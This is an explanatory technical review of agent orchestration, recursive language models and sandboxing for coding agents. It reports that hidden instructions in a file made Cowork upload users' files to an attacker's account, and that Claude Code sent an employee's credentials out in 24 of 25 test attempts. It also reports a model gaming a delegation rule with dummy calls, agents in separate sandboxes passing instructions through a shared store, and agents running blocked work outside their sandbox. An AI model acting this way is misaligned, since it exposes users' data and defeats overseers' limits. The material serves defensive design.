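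K2.6 also introduced Claw Groups, an experimental feature in which the orchestrator directs agents that users bring. These agents can run any model on any device, with their own tools and memory, and people can take part too. When an agent fails or stalls, the orchestrator reassigns its task. This lets the swarm use a variety of models, which it lacked before, but the orchestrator depends on agents it never trained with, running in environments that Moonshot AI doesn't control.

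Moonshot AI still offers the swarm with K3, and one of its examples used more than 20 subagents at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. The company warns that K3 can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous. In a swarm whose subagents can't see one another's work, each could settle the same ambiguity differently. Moonshot says it plans to let subagents communicate directly, which might reduce this problem. K3.1 Pro followed in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the model as K3 with further training and reports especially large gains on work that takes repeated coding, debugging and revision.

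### Building each subagent to order

K2.5's orchestrator writes a subagent's instructions but doesn't choose its model. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets its orchestrator assemble each subagent from an instruction, the context it needs, a set of tools and a model. This orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or finish with an answer. It delegates one subtask at a time, so any improvement has to come from dividing the work well rather than from doing it in parallel.

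With Gemini 3 Flash as both orchestrator and subagents, AOrchestra scored 80.0% on GAIA, a set of practical questions that involve web searches and files. The best competing system scored 66.1% with the same model. AOrchestra also led by 18.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and by 18 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Its advantage shrank with other subagents. With DeepSeek-V3.2 or Claude Haiku 4.5, it led on Terminal-Bench by one task out of 70. With DeepSeek on SWE-Bench Verified, it scored 76%, while a minimal coding agent scored 84%.

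AOrchestra was also expensive, at $0.79 per GAIA question, compared with $0.07 for a simple single agent that used the same model and scored 49.1%. Both could take up to 500 steps, but the single agent usually stopped early, so some of AOrchestra's gain may come from working for longer. A training experiment suggests the same. After Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 2,000 records of Gemini orchestrating, its GAIA score rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, but it also made 56% more attempts and its cost nearly doubled.

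The most useful result for other orchestrators is that AOrchestra did best when the orchestrator selected what context to give each subagent. It got 96% of 50 GAIA questions right this way, compared with 86% when subagents received only their instructions and 84% when they received the orchestrator's whole history. These differences amount to five or six questions, so the test needs repeating on a larger sample, but they suggest that too much context can hurt a subagent's performance about as much as too little.

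### When teams help and when they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra reasoning. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total number of reasoning rounds. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without training any of them to orchestrate. The table shows the average single-agent score and its relative change with two kinds of team. In one, an orchestrator directed the workers. In the other, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers.

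| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | With an orchestrator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9 | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8 | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4 | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (Minecraft crafting) | 56.8 | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Across all the benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3%. The financial tasks suit a team because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In PlanCraft, each action depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see. It wasted much of its budget on messages.

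Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Their results fit this rule only loosely. On Workbench, agents that debated improved on the single agent's 62.9% by 5.6%. On Terminal-Bench, an orchestrator lowered performance even though the single agent scored well below 45%. The 45% figure also depends on an estimated effect of team size that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whether the subtasks depend on each other seems to be a better guide to whether a team will help.

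They also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among separate agents and 4.4 under an orchestrator. These factors are estimates, based on the agents' token use, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, so they don't show that an orchestrator catches most mistakes. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Once the analysis accounted for the other measures of coordination, error growth had no significant relation to performance.

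The small losses on SWE-bench Verified may be noise, since each combination of model and team attempted only 20 of its tasks. The large effects in finance and PlanCraft are much less likely to be noise, and the matching of effort doesn't account for the losses. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well.

A trained orchestrator could in principle learn to work alone on tasks like PlanCraft, which the prompted orchestrators did not do. Neither BrowseComp nor WideSearch tests whether K2.5 learned this, because both reward broad searching. Both sets of results cover web search, and the effects there are similar in size. Debating agents beat a single agent by 9.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, and orchestrated agents beat it by 0.2%. K2.5's swarm beat a single K2.5 with context management by 4.7% on the original BrowseComp.

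## How recursive language models coordinate other models through a program

Kimi K2.5's orchestrator must write instructions for each subagent, which becomes impractical when a task needs thousands of model calls. A recursive language model (RLM) instead writes a short program that makes the calls. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab of MIT proposed the method in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), which they revised in May 2026. Despite its name, an RLM is a harness around an existing model such as GPT-5, so developers can use it without training anything.

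The harness stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session and gives the main model only the input's length and beginning. The main model writes code to inspect the input. The harness runs the code, returns the first part of the printed output, and prompts the model for more code. The code can call a function that sends text to a worker model and returns the reply. The loop ends when the code puts its answer in a variable called Final.

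*Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already let a model's code session start further sessions for subtasks. RLMs also let the code split up the input itself, however long, and pass the pieces around.

### Counting complaints in 1,000 letters

Suppose a company wants to know how many of 1,000 customer letters complain about late delivery. At 2,000 characters each, the letters come to about 500,000 tokens, nearly twice what GPT-5 can take in at once. A keyword search would miss complaints that don't use words like "late" or "delay", so a model has to read every letter.

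On its first turn, the main model prints the first few hundred characters and sees that a line of dashes separates the letters. On its second turn, it writes a program like this:

```
letters = split(context, "-----")
count = 0
for each batch of 5 letters:
    answers = ask_worker("Does each letter complain about late
                          delivery? Answer yes or no for each.", batch)
    if there are not exactly 5 answers: ask again
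    count = count + number of "yes" answers
Final = count
```

The loop makes 200 worker calls, so with the main model's two turns, the job takes 202 model calls, plus any repeats. The main model has read only the start of the first letter.

The batch size determines the number of worker calls. One letter per call would take 1,000 calls and fifty per call would take 20, but a worker with fifty letters is more likely to skip one. Zhang and colleagues included a similar example in their instructions for the open model Qwen3-Coder, telling it to split 1,000 lines into chunks of five. Without a warning about the number of calls, the model made thousands of them for basic tasks.

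An ordinary agent can also use another model as a tool, but it has to write out each call, so the letters would pass through its own context. The Conductor's calls to itself have a similar limit, since each one produces another written workflow of at most five steps.

### Where the gains come from

Zhang and colleagues tested RLMs on four benchmarks. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about large code repositories. In this version of BrowseComp-Plus, the evidence for each answer is hidden among 1,000 documents. OOLONG resembles the letter example, with questions about how often different categories occur in a long list. OOLONG-Pairs tasks require finding every pair of users who meet some condition. GPT-5 was the main model and GPT-5-mini the worker, but Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows percentage scores and, where the researchers reported it, the average cost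 per task.

| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Agent that summarises as it reads | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code, input in a file | 62.0 ($1.25) | 84.0 ($2.03) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |
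| RLM without workers | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM with workers | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| RLM, three levels deep | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On the first two benchmarks, most of the gain comes from keeping the input outside the context. When OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, could open the input as a file, it did slightly better on them than the RLM with workers. Workers matter more on OOLONG, where they raised the RLM's score by 20 points, because code alone cannot determine what a sentence means. On OOLONG-Pairs, even the RLM without workers scored far higher than the coding agents, probably because it can return a variable as its answer instead of writing out thousands of pairs. OOLONG had only 50 tasks and OOLONG-Pairs 20, so small differences in their scores are weak evidence.

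The RLM can be cheap because it doesn't have to read everything. In one BrowseComp-Plus task with 8.3 million tokens of documents, GPT-5 searched for keywords, found a promising article and made three worker calls to extract and check the answer. The task cost 8 cents. But on OOLONG, which requires reading nearly every line, the RLM cost three times as much as GPT-5 alone.

Outside tests are less favourable to RLMs. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares three systems, all using GPT-5, on 199 OOLONG questions with inputs of up to 4 million tokens. The coding agent Codex scored 71.75%, an RLM 64.38%, and Lumer and colleagues' own system 81.36%. Their system also uses a program to start workers, but each worker is a complete agent with files, search and a command line. They credit the harness for the improvement, since the model was the same. However, they took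 the other two scores from an earlier paper and did not measure their system's token use, so extra computing may explain part of the gain.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tested RLMs with two other models on 20 questions per condition. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% alone to 60.0% as an RLM, while DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1%. DeepSeek's gain may have come more from correct formatting than from better reasoning, since according to Wang's notes on an early run, DeepSeek alone had found the answers but scored zero because it gave them in the wrong format. On a simple search for one phrase in a long text, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 100% alone to 85% as an RLM, and its time rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds.

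### Prompted and trained versions

Every RLM in the table was a prompted model. GPT-5 received a description of the Python session and several worked examples. Zhang and colleagues found that such examples improved its first attempt at dividing a task, even when they were unrelated to it.

Prompted models don't reliably use workers at the right times. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% as an RLM, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Adding detailed instructions to extract the subproblems, send each to a worker and verify every answer before using it raised the overall score to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. People wrote much of this orchestration strategy, as they did with Anthropic's rules for its lead agent.

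Zhang and colleagues also trained two small models for the role:

- **Qwen3-8B** learned by imitation from about 1,000 records of the much larger Qwen3-Coder working as an RLM. Its scores on the four benchmarks rose by a median of 28%, and it worked more than three times as fast. The training took 48 hours of H100 time.
- **Qwen3-4B** learned by reinforcement learning to find repeated passages in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. It also improved on texts of up to a million tokens with more passages to track.

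The imitation data covered only the main model's turns. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that answering a question as a worker is ordinary work for a language model, and that the hard part is learning to run the session. They had to correct the data before training because Qwen3-Coder had misused the final-answer command in 16% of turns.

### Calling tools from code

Anthropic applies the same principle to tools in *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to outside services through tool servers. Normally, the harness loads a description of every tool into the model's context, and every result passes through the context too. If a user asks Claude to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer database, Claude reads the transcript and then writes it out again to save it. For a two-hour meeting, that can add 50,000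 tokens.

Anthropic's alternative presents the tools as files of code. Claude reads the descriptions of the two tools it needs and writes a program that fetches the transcript into a variable and passes the variable to the database. The transcript stays in the sandbox's memory, and the model receives only what the program prints or returns.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* presented calling tools from code as a product feature. In its example, Claude must find which of 20 employees overspent their travel budgets. Claude writes one script that fetches everyone's expenses, adds them up and prints only the names of the two or three who did, so the more than 2,000 expense lines never enter its context. Whenever the script calls a tool, it pauses while the developer's application runs the tool and sends back the result.

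Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, gives further measurements. The software company Red Hat tested its own version in *Code execution with MCP* (2026).

| Test | Effect of calling tools from code |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's example with many tool servers | 150,000 tokens reduced to 2,000 (−98.7%) |
| Complex research tasks | 43,588 tokens reduced to 27,297 (−37%) |
| Project management with 75 tools | 38% fewer input tokens, same accuracy |
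| Web research benchmarks | 24% fewer input tokens, scores 11% higher |
| τ²-Bench customer service | 8% higher cost, same scores |
| Red Hat's test | 53% less token overhead |

The 98.7% figure is an illustration and depends on a very large collection of tools. Savings of 20–40% are more typical, and Anthropic reports that range for real requests with 10 to 49 tools. τ²-Bench shows no gain because Claude has to think about each result before choosing the next call.

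These savings differ from an RLM's. Adding up expenses takes no judgement, so no model has to use tokens reading them. A model still has to read the 1,000 letters, and the RLM only moves that reading from the main model to cheaper worker models.

The model also can't notice anything odd in data kept out of its context. If a program dropped the sales manager's March figures, Claude would see only a plausible total.

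### Loops need limits

A program can make far more model calls than its author intended. To look for duplicate letters, the main model might add a second loop that sends every pair to a worker, which would take 499,500 calls. Greater recursion depth can also multiply the calls. At depth 1, workers are ordinary model calls, while at depth 2 each worker can run its own program. If every program made 200 calls, there would be 40,000 calls at the second level and 8 million at the third.

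GPT-5 stayed far below this in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the average cost with three levels was at most 51 cents per task. But a few runs were very expensive. On OOLONG with two levels, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. Adding a second level also lowered Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score from 48% to 26%. The model often made programming errors, and deeper recursion let its workers make them too.

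A failure on an OOLONG-Pairs task also shows why repetition needs a limit. Qwen3-Coder had workers label the entries in batches of 100, then used ordinary code to build the full list of pairs and store it in a variable. The answer appeared complete, but the model started checking it and repeated the whole process five times. It finally returned a wrong answer that it had written itself instead of the stored list.

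*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports that the original RLM software has no budget for model calls, and adds a counter that shows the model how many calls remain and when to finish. The paper also tested a rule that every piece of code must call a worker. The model satisfied the rule with dummy calls and kept solving the task itself, so the number of calls is a poor measure of delegation.

The model can ignore a counter, but a limit in the harness stops the program whatever the model does. Lumer and colleagues' system allows three levels by default. Claude Code's dynamic workflows, in which Claude writes a script that directs many subagents, were limited to 1,000 agents per run and 16 at a time during their research preview, according to a guide from Inventive HQ. With one agent per letter, the complaint count would use all 1,000 before any checking. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026)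 replaces loops written by the model with loops that the harness controls. These loops are guaranteed to end, but the model can no longer design its own kind of loop.

### A plan that people can read and rerun

A program makes the orchestrator's plan explicit. Before counting all 1,000 letters, the company could test the program on 50 that an employee has already counted, and a programmer could check that it handles missing answers. Neither check is easy when a model decides each step as it goes.

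Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that users can read a dynamic workflow's script before approving it, compare it with an earlier version, edit it and save it as a command. The script can't use the clock or random numbers, so that a relaunched run makes the same requests. If someone stops and relaunches a run, agents that had finished return their saved results. A new run can still give different answers because the subagents are language models. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* warns that workflows use meaningfully more tokens than a typical session.

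### Recording what the program did

The program specifies the intended steps, so a separate log is needed to record what actually happened. In the letter example, the main model's messages contain the loop but none of the 200 exchanges with workers. In Lumer and colleagues' system, the parent agent receives only the combined output and can't see its subagents' reasoning, tool calls or changes to files. Their paper first says that the parent wrote a script to start subagents in every run, but later says that in a few runs the parent answered directly without one.

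Missing work is easy to overlook. Anthropic's sample workflow script removes the empty results left by failed agents before continuing. If the letter program did this and ten batches failed, the final count would silently leave out 50 letters. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-Coder had to compare two categories across 3,182 questions without estimating, but one of its counting loops stopped after 1,000 questions. Its answer was still right, so scoring only the answer would not reveal the shortcut.

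A useful log for the letters would record which ones went into each batch, which worker read them, its answer, and any errors or repeats. The public RLM software, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, can save a full record of the code and worker calls if developers switch this on. Anthropic advises developers to log every tool call and result, and it labels each call with the piece of code that made it. Timing also matters in newer systems such as *Prime Agent* (2026), where the main program keeps working while its subagents run and receives their results later.

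### A sandbox with a way out

The letter program has to reach a model, so it can't run in a sandbox with no outside connection, as a program that only adds up numbers could. By default, the public RLM software avoids this problem by running generated code on the user's machine, in the same process as the harness. Its developers consider this reasonable for simple local tests but not for production. Their Docker version runs the code in a container and passes model requests through a proxy, a small program outside the container.

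The proxy gives developers a place to enforce limits, such as accepting requests only for approved models and refusing any call after the 200th. But every permitted request also carries data out of the sandbox. A prompt injection in a letter can also make a worker return a false answer to the running program. If the program only counts yes-or-no answers, the worst result is a wrong count, but if it executes replies as code, the letter's author could run commands inside the sandbox. Anthropic warns of the same risk with tool results and tells developers to validate anything from an outside source.

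## How external sandboxes limit what generated code can do

In the container version of the public RLM software, generated code can connect to the outside only through a proxy that forwards its model requests. In November 2026, the programmer Simon Willison and the AI research lab Prime Radiant released tools that put similar limits on coding agents. The agent, which can be Claude Code, Codex or Pi, runs on the user's Mac but sends each command to a separate Linux system, where the command can reach only the folders and network addresses the user has permitted. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) calls this an external sandbox. The sandbox is outside the agent, but both can run on the same computer.

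An older way to control an agent is to have the user approve each action. Willison objects that this is slow and that people soon approve everything without thinking. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) supports the objection, reporting that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. Claude Code and Codex can also have a second AI model review each action, but Anthropic's reviewer stops only about 83% of the cases where Claude oversteps.

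A sandbox enforces the same limits whatever a model outputs. Willison thinks this matters most for cheap models and models that run on the user's own computer, because they make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection. An orchestrator trained to save money will often choose cheap worker models, so it needs a sandbox for the same reason.

### What crosses the boundary

A sandbox can also enclose the whole agent. Willison kept the agent outside so that it couldn't modify itself or its immediate environment, and so that the boundary would be easier to audit. Anthropic did the same with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, for a more practical reason. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent out and left code execution inside, so Claude can now respond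 and help fix the problem when that happens.

The original design had one advantage, which was that no program outside the virtual machine could grant exceptions, because everything ran inside it. An agent that runs outside usually has its own tools for reading and editing files, and these can bypass the sandbox. Willison's instructions for Pi therefore turn off its built-in tools, so file reads and edits also go through the sandbox.

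Willison's diagram shows two ways out of the Linux system, the shared folders and the network proxy. As with Fugu, the agent also passes the output of every command to a model, which in practice is a third way out. O’Shei (2026) writes in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution* that a local sandbox keeps source code off other companies' servers, but this is true only if the model is also local. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox.

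### Five kinds of isolation

Willison's tools come in three versions, based on WebAssembly, Apple Containers and QEMU. Each version isolates code from the rest of the computer differently, but all three accept the same requests, so any supported agent works with any version.

The most important feature of such a separation is how the code reaches the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs use system calls to request the kernel's services, such as opening a file or making a network connection.

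The lightest kind of isolation runs the program directly on the user's system (the host) and has the kernel block some of its requests. macOS does this with Seatbelt, and a common tool on Linux is bubblewrap. The program shares the host's kernel and installed software, and also its files unless a rule hides them. It starts almost immediately, and Anthropic describes the slowdown in Claude Code as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower. Most programs work unchanged because they already run on the host, but a few need access that the rules forbid. In May 2026, Anthropic listed Docker, a popular tool for running containers, as incompatible.

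A container has its own files, installed software and list of processes, but it shares the host's kernel. Programs in it run at close to normal speed, and the container usually starts in about a second. The main inconvenience is having to prepare an image, a package with everything the program needs. Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so a Mac can run them only inside a virtual machine.

A user-space kernel puts another program between the code and the host's kernel. The best-known example is gVisor, which Anthropic uses when Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service. gVisor handles the code's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. This slows down every system call, so a job that opens thousands of small files is slowed more than one that does long calculations. Programs that rely on a system call gVisor doesn't support will fail. The developers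 of openblox, a small sandbox built on gVisor, recommend it to companies that find a plain container too weak but don't want their customers' data on a hosted sandbox service.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. It shares only the physical machine and the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, with other virtual machines. Booting a second operating system takes time and memory, so many agent services use microVMs, which leave out most of the simulated hardware. Adwankar, in *The box an agent runs in*, examined the machine behind a Claude Code cloud session and found a Firecracker microVM. Its first process started after about 430 milliseconds, but the agent took 6.4 seconds to start, so most of the wait came after the kernel had booted. The online programming service Replit has also moved to microVMs with separate Linux kernels, a change that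 covers hundreds of millions of projects (Abdulhussein, 2026, *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1*).

Two of Willison's versions belong in this group. One uses Apple Containers, which runs each Linux container in its own small virtual machine. The other uses Quicksand, a Microsoft tool based on QEMU, which can simulate a complete computer. QEMU is fast when it can use the processor's built-in support for virtual machines and much slower when it has to imitate the processor in software.

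Ordinary Linux programs run well in a virtual machine, but starting one virtual machine inside another often fails. Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5, working in a cloud session, to test a microVM tool. The tool couldn't start because the session was already running in a microVM that didn't allow a second one inside it. Companies using Cowork have found that their computers' security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that these don't replace live monitoring.

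WebAssembly is a format for programs that run inside another program, such as a web browser. The code shares the host program's process, but it can't access files or the network unless the host provides a function for doing so. Small WebAssembly programs start very quickly, but compatibility is a problem because programs must first be compiled for the format. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, Willison needed a custom build of a small version of Python. By default, that build lost all its variables between runs, and making them persist was the hardest part of the project.

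Willison's WebAssembly version of the external sandbox avoids this problem with v86, an emulator that imitates an entire PC. It boots a compact version of Linux called Alpine, so ordinary command-line programs work. It is also the easiest version to install. A user with a recent copy of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, can start the sandbox with one command and Pi with another. Everything runs more slowly, though, because software imitates the processor. When Willison (2026) put v86 in a web page in January, it typically took 10 to 30 seconds to boot. The emulated processor is also an old 32-bit type, so programs available only for 64-bit machines won't run.

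Any of these methods can have flaws in its software or setup, so a sandbox reduces risk but doesn't remove it.

### Setting the limits

Strong isolation is of little use if the sandbox's operator gives the generated code too much access. Files, network access, credentials, running time and memory each need their own limits, because limiting one does not limit the others.

**Files.** The user chooses which folders the code can access and whether it can change them. Willison's sample command gives the sandbox read and write access to the current project, so a faulty program can't touch the user's photos but can delete the project. Cowork also has a setting between read-only and full access that lets Claude write files in a folder but not delete them.

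**Network.** Willison's sandboxes have no network access by default. If the user turns it on, a proxy checks every request against an allowlist of addresses and logs it. The user can change the list on a web page while the sandbox is running. O'Shei warns that this convenience tempts developers to permit one address after another until little isolation is left. Real software projects depend on databases and internal company services, and their tests fail when the sandbox can't reach them.

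Even a short allowlist can permit more than its owner intended. Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's address, since Claude can't work without it. Someone outside the company showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic has since added a second proxy that accepts only requests made with the session's own access token. The company now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to use everything the address offers.

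Fable 5's microVM test is a harmless example of the same point. When the tool wouldn't start in the cloud session, Claude wrote a job that ran the tests on computers belonging to GitHub, the code-hosting service. The user had asked for those tests, and Willison admired the solution. But it also means that a model in a sandbox with access to GitHub could run code on machines the sandbox didn't restrict.

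**Credentials.** A program may need a key to use an outside service, but it doesn't need to see the key. Willison's proxy adds the real key to a request after the request has left the sandbox. A hosted service called Deno Sandbox, which Willison described in February, does this with a placeholder:

1. The developer gives the service a secret key and names the address where it may be used.
2. The code in the sandbox receives a meaningless string in place of the key and puts it in its request.
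3. The proxy checks the destination and, if it is the named one, swaps the string for the key.

If the code prints the key or sends it elsewhere, only the meaningless string gets out. To replace that string with the real key in an encrypted request, the proxy has to decrypt the request and encrypt it again. A proxy that checks only addresses doesn't do this. The code can still use the key at the right address, for example to run up a bill or delete records, so the key should have narrow permissions. Cowork keeps the user's credentials on the host and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke separately.

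An internal test at Anthropic shows why credentials should be kept out of an agent's reach. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A model checking for suspicious instructions would see little sign of an attack, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access protect against this kind of attack.

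**Time and memory.** Code that can't reach any files or network addresses can still tie up the processor with an endless loop or use up the computer's memory by loading too much data. Monty, a restricted version of Python, lets developers limit running time and memory, and both limits worked when Willison had Claude Code test them. openblox also caps disk space and the number of processes. The process cap is useful because a program can start copies of itself.

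### Converting 200 files

Suppose the sales manager has 200 invoices in an old file format and asks an agent to convert them to spreadsheets and add up the totals. The agent writes a program, and the sandbox runs it under these limits:

- It can read the folder of invoices but not change it.
- It can write to one empty output folder.
- It has no network access and no credentials.
- It has to finish within ten minutes and use at most two gigabytes of memory.

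If each invoice takes about a second, the job needs less than four minutes, so the time limit leaves a reasonable margin. The table shows what happens if the program has various faults.

| Fault in the program | Result |
|---|---|
| It deletes each invoice after converting it | The deletion fails and all 200 invoices survive |
| It loops forever on invoice 73 | The sandbox stops it after ten minutes, with 72 invoices converted |
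| It loads more than two gigabytes of data | The sandbox stops it and the manager's computer keeps working |
| It uploads invoices to an online converter | The connection fails |
| Two offices used the same file name, so one spreadsheet replaces another | The program finishes with 199 spreadsheets |
| It reads the German figure 1.250 as 1.25 | The program finishes with a wrong total |

The sandbox contains the first four faults. It can't catch the last two, because the program only writes to a folder it is allowed to use. In the last case, an invoice for €1,250 adds €1.25 to the total, and the spreadsheet looks normal. The manager could catch the missing file by counting the spreadsheets, and the wrong figure by trying the program on ten invoices with known totals. The sandbox's limits also no longer apply when the manager opens a converted file on an ordinary computer.

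Now suppose some invoices are in dollars and the program needs exchange rates. The manager could put a currency website on the allowlist, but the program could then also send the invoices to that website. A safer solution is to download the rates beforehand and put them in the read-only folder, so the program needs no network access.

### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex have their own sandboxes, which use the lightest kind of isolation. Both use Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, while Codex combines bubblewrap with Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts access to files, according to a guide hosted by Mintlify. The table is based on the companies' documentation from June to November 2026.

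| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | The workspace and temporary folders |
| Network access by default | Claude Code asks about each new address | Off |
| Windows | Only through WSL2, a Linux system within Windows | Yes |

Codex has the stricter defaults. OpenAI describes three modes. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. The normal mode lets it edit files and run routine commands within the workspace, and full access removes the sandbox. Users who turn on network access can restrict it to certain addresses through a proxy. OpenAI's newer *Permissions* page describes user-defined profiles and three built-in ones that closely resemble these modes.

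According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not Claude's own tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. If a user forbids sandboxed commands to read a file, Claude can still open it with the Read tool unless another rule prevents that. The sandbox also does not cover connections to outside tool servers.

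When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it without the sandbox. The user or the reviewing model normally has to approve the retry, but if the user has already created a rule allowing that command, the retry runs without a prompt. Someone who wrote the rule to avoid constant prompts may not realise this. Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start. Users can turn off both behaviours in the settings, and companies can turn them off for all employees.

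Anthropic's sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because commands inside it can usually run without the user's approval. But Anthropic considers it insufficient for unattended work and advises users to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate program called the sandbox runtime. The runtime applies the sandbox's restrictions to everything Claude Code does. It also blocks changes to certain files that other programs run automatically, because a command could otherwise add instructions that would later run outside the sandbox.

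OpenAI describes a stricter set-up for its own staff. It rules out the full-access mode, permits the addresses it expects Codex to need, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex users can also apply the sandbox to other software. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives the example of a tool server, which is one of the things Claude Code's basic sandbox does not cover.

Built-in sandboxes suit people who use one agent and want its commands to work with the software already on their computer. Willison's version takes more setup, and the project's tools have to run on the sandbox's Linux system, but it applies the same limits to whichever agent or model the user tries. That would help with a system like Fugu, where the user can't tell which worker wrote a command.

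### A thousand sandboxes at once

Reinforcement learning needs many more sandboxes. Sakana AI trained the Conductor on 64 attempts at each question. A programming agent may download a project, install software, edit files and run tests in every attempt. If the attempts shared a folder, the agent in one attempt could break another attempt's tests or copy its solution. Each attempt therefore needs its own sandbox, which the training system has to create, supervise and delete.

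*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software for this job, built at Microsoft Research with two American universities. It runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers on many machines. Like Willison's tools, it keeps the model outside the sandbox. A training program requests a sandbox from a central service and specifies an image with the software the task requires. The service starts a container from that image and copies in a small server that receives commands and returns their output. Because Orchard adds the server at start-up, researchers don't have to rebuild hundreds of different images to include it.

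After start-up, commands go straight to the server in the container and skip the central service. Peng and colleagues measured an average delay of 0.28 seconds per command, so an attempt with 50 commands would be delayed by about 14 seconds in total. The expensive chips that run the model may sit idle during that time. All 1,000 sandboxes in a stress test worked.

Orchard can restrict each sandbox's network access and computing resources. When a command exceeds its time limit, the server stops the command and every process it started, because a test program left running could interfere with the next command. Orchard also deletes any sandbox whose training program has stopped sending regular signals. Otherwise, a crash during training could leave hundreds of sandboxes running at the laboratory's expense.

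Peng and colleagues estimated the cost of running 128 sandboxes for 240 hours, each with two processor cores and eight gigabytes of memory:

| Service | Total cost | Cost per sandbox per hour |
|---|---|---|
| E2B or Daytona, two hosted services | $7,078 | 23 cents |
| Orchard at normal cloud prices | $3,362 | 11 cents |
| Orchard on spare cloud capacity | $673 | 2 cents |

The lowest price relies on spare capacity, which cloud companies can take back at short notice, interrupting an attempt. A laboratory that uses Orchard also has to run its own cluster, which takes staff time that a hosted service includes in its price. Even so, a tenfold difference in price is large enough to determine whether a university group can afford this kind of training.

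Sandboxes that can all reach the same service are not completely isolated from one another. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on a case in which agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store of downloaded software, and these changed what the other agents did. A shared store saves a lot of downloading, but if a training system lets agents write to it, they can use it to communicate.

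Peng and colleagues used Orchard to train agents for programming, web browsing and office tasks. For programming, they started with 107,000 recorded attempts by larger models. Many training methods discard failed attempts, but Orchard's method estimates after each step whether the agent has come closer to a solution, and keeps the stretches in which it made progress. This partly addresses the credit assignment problem.

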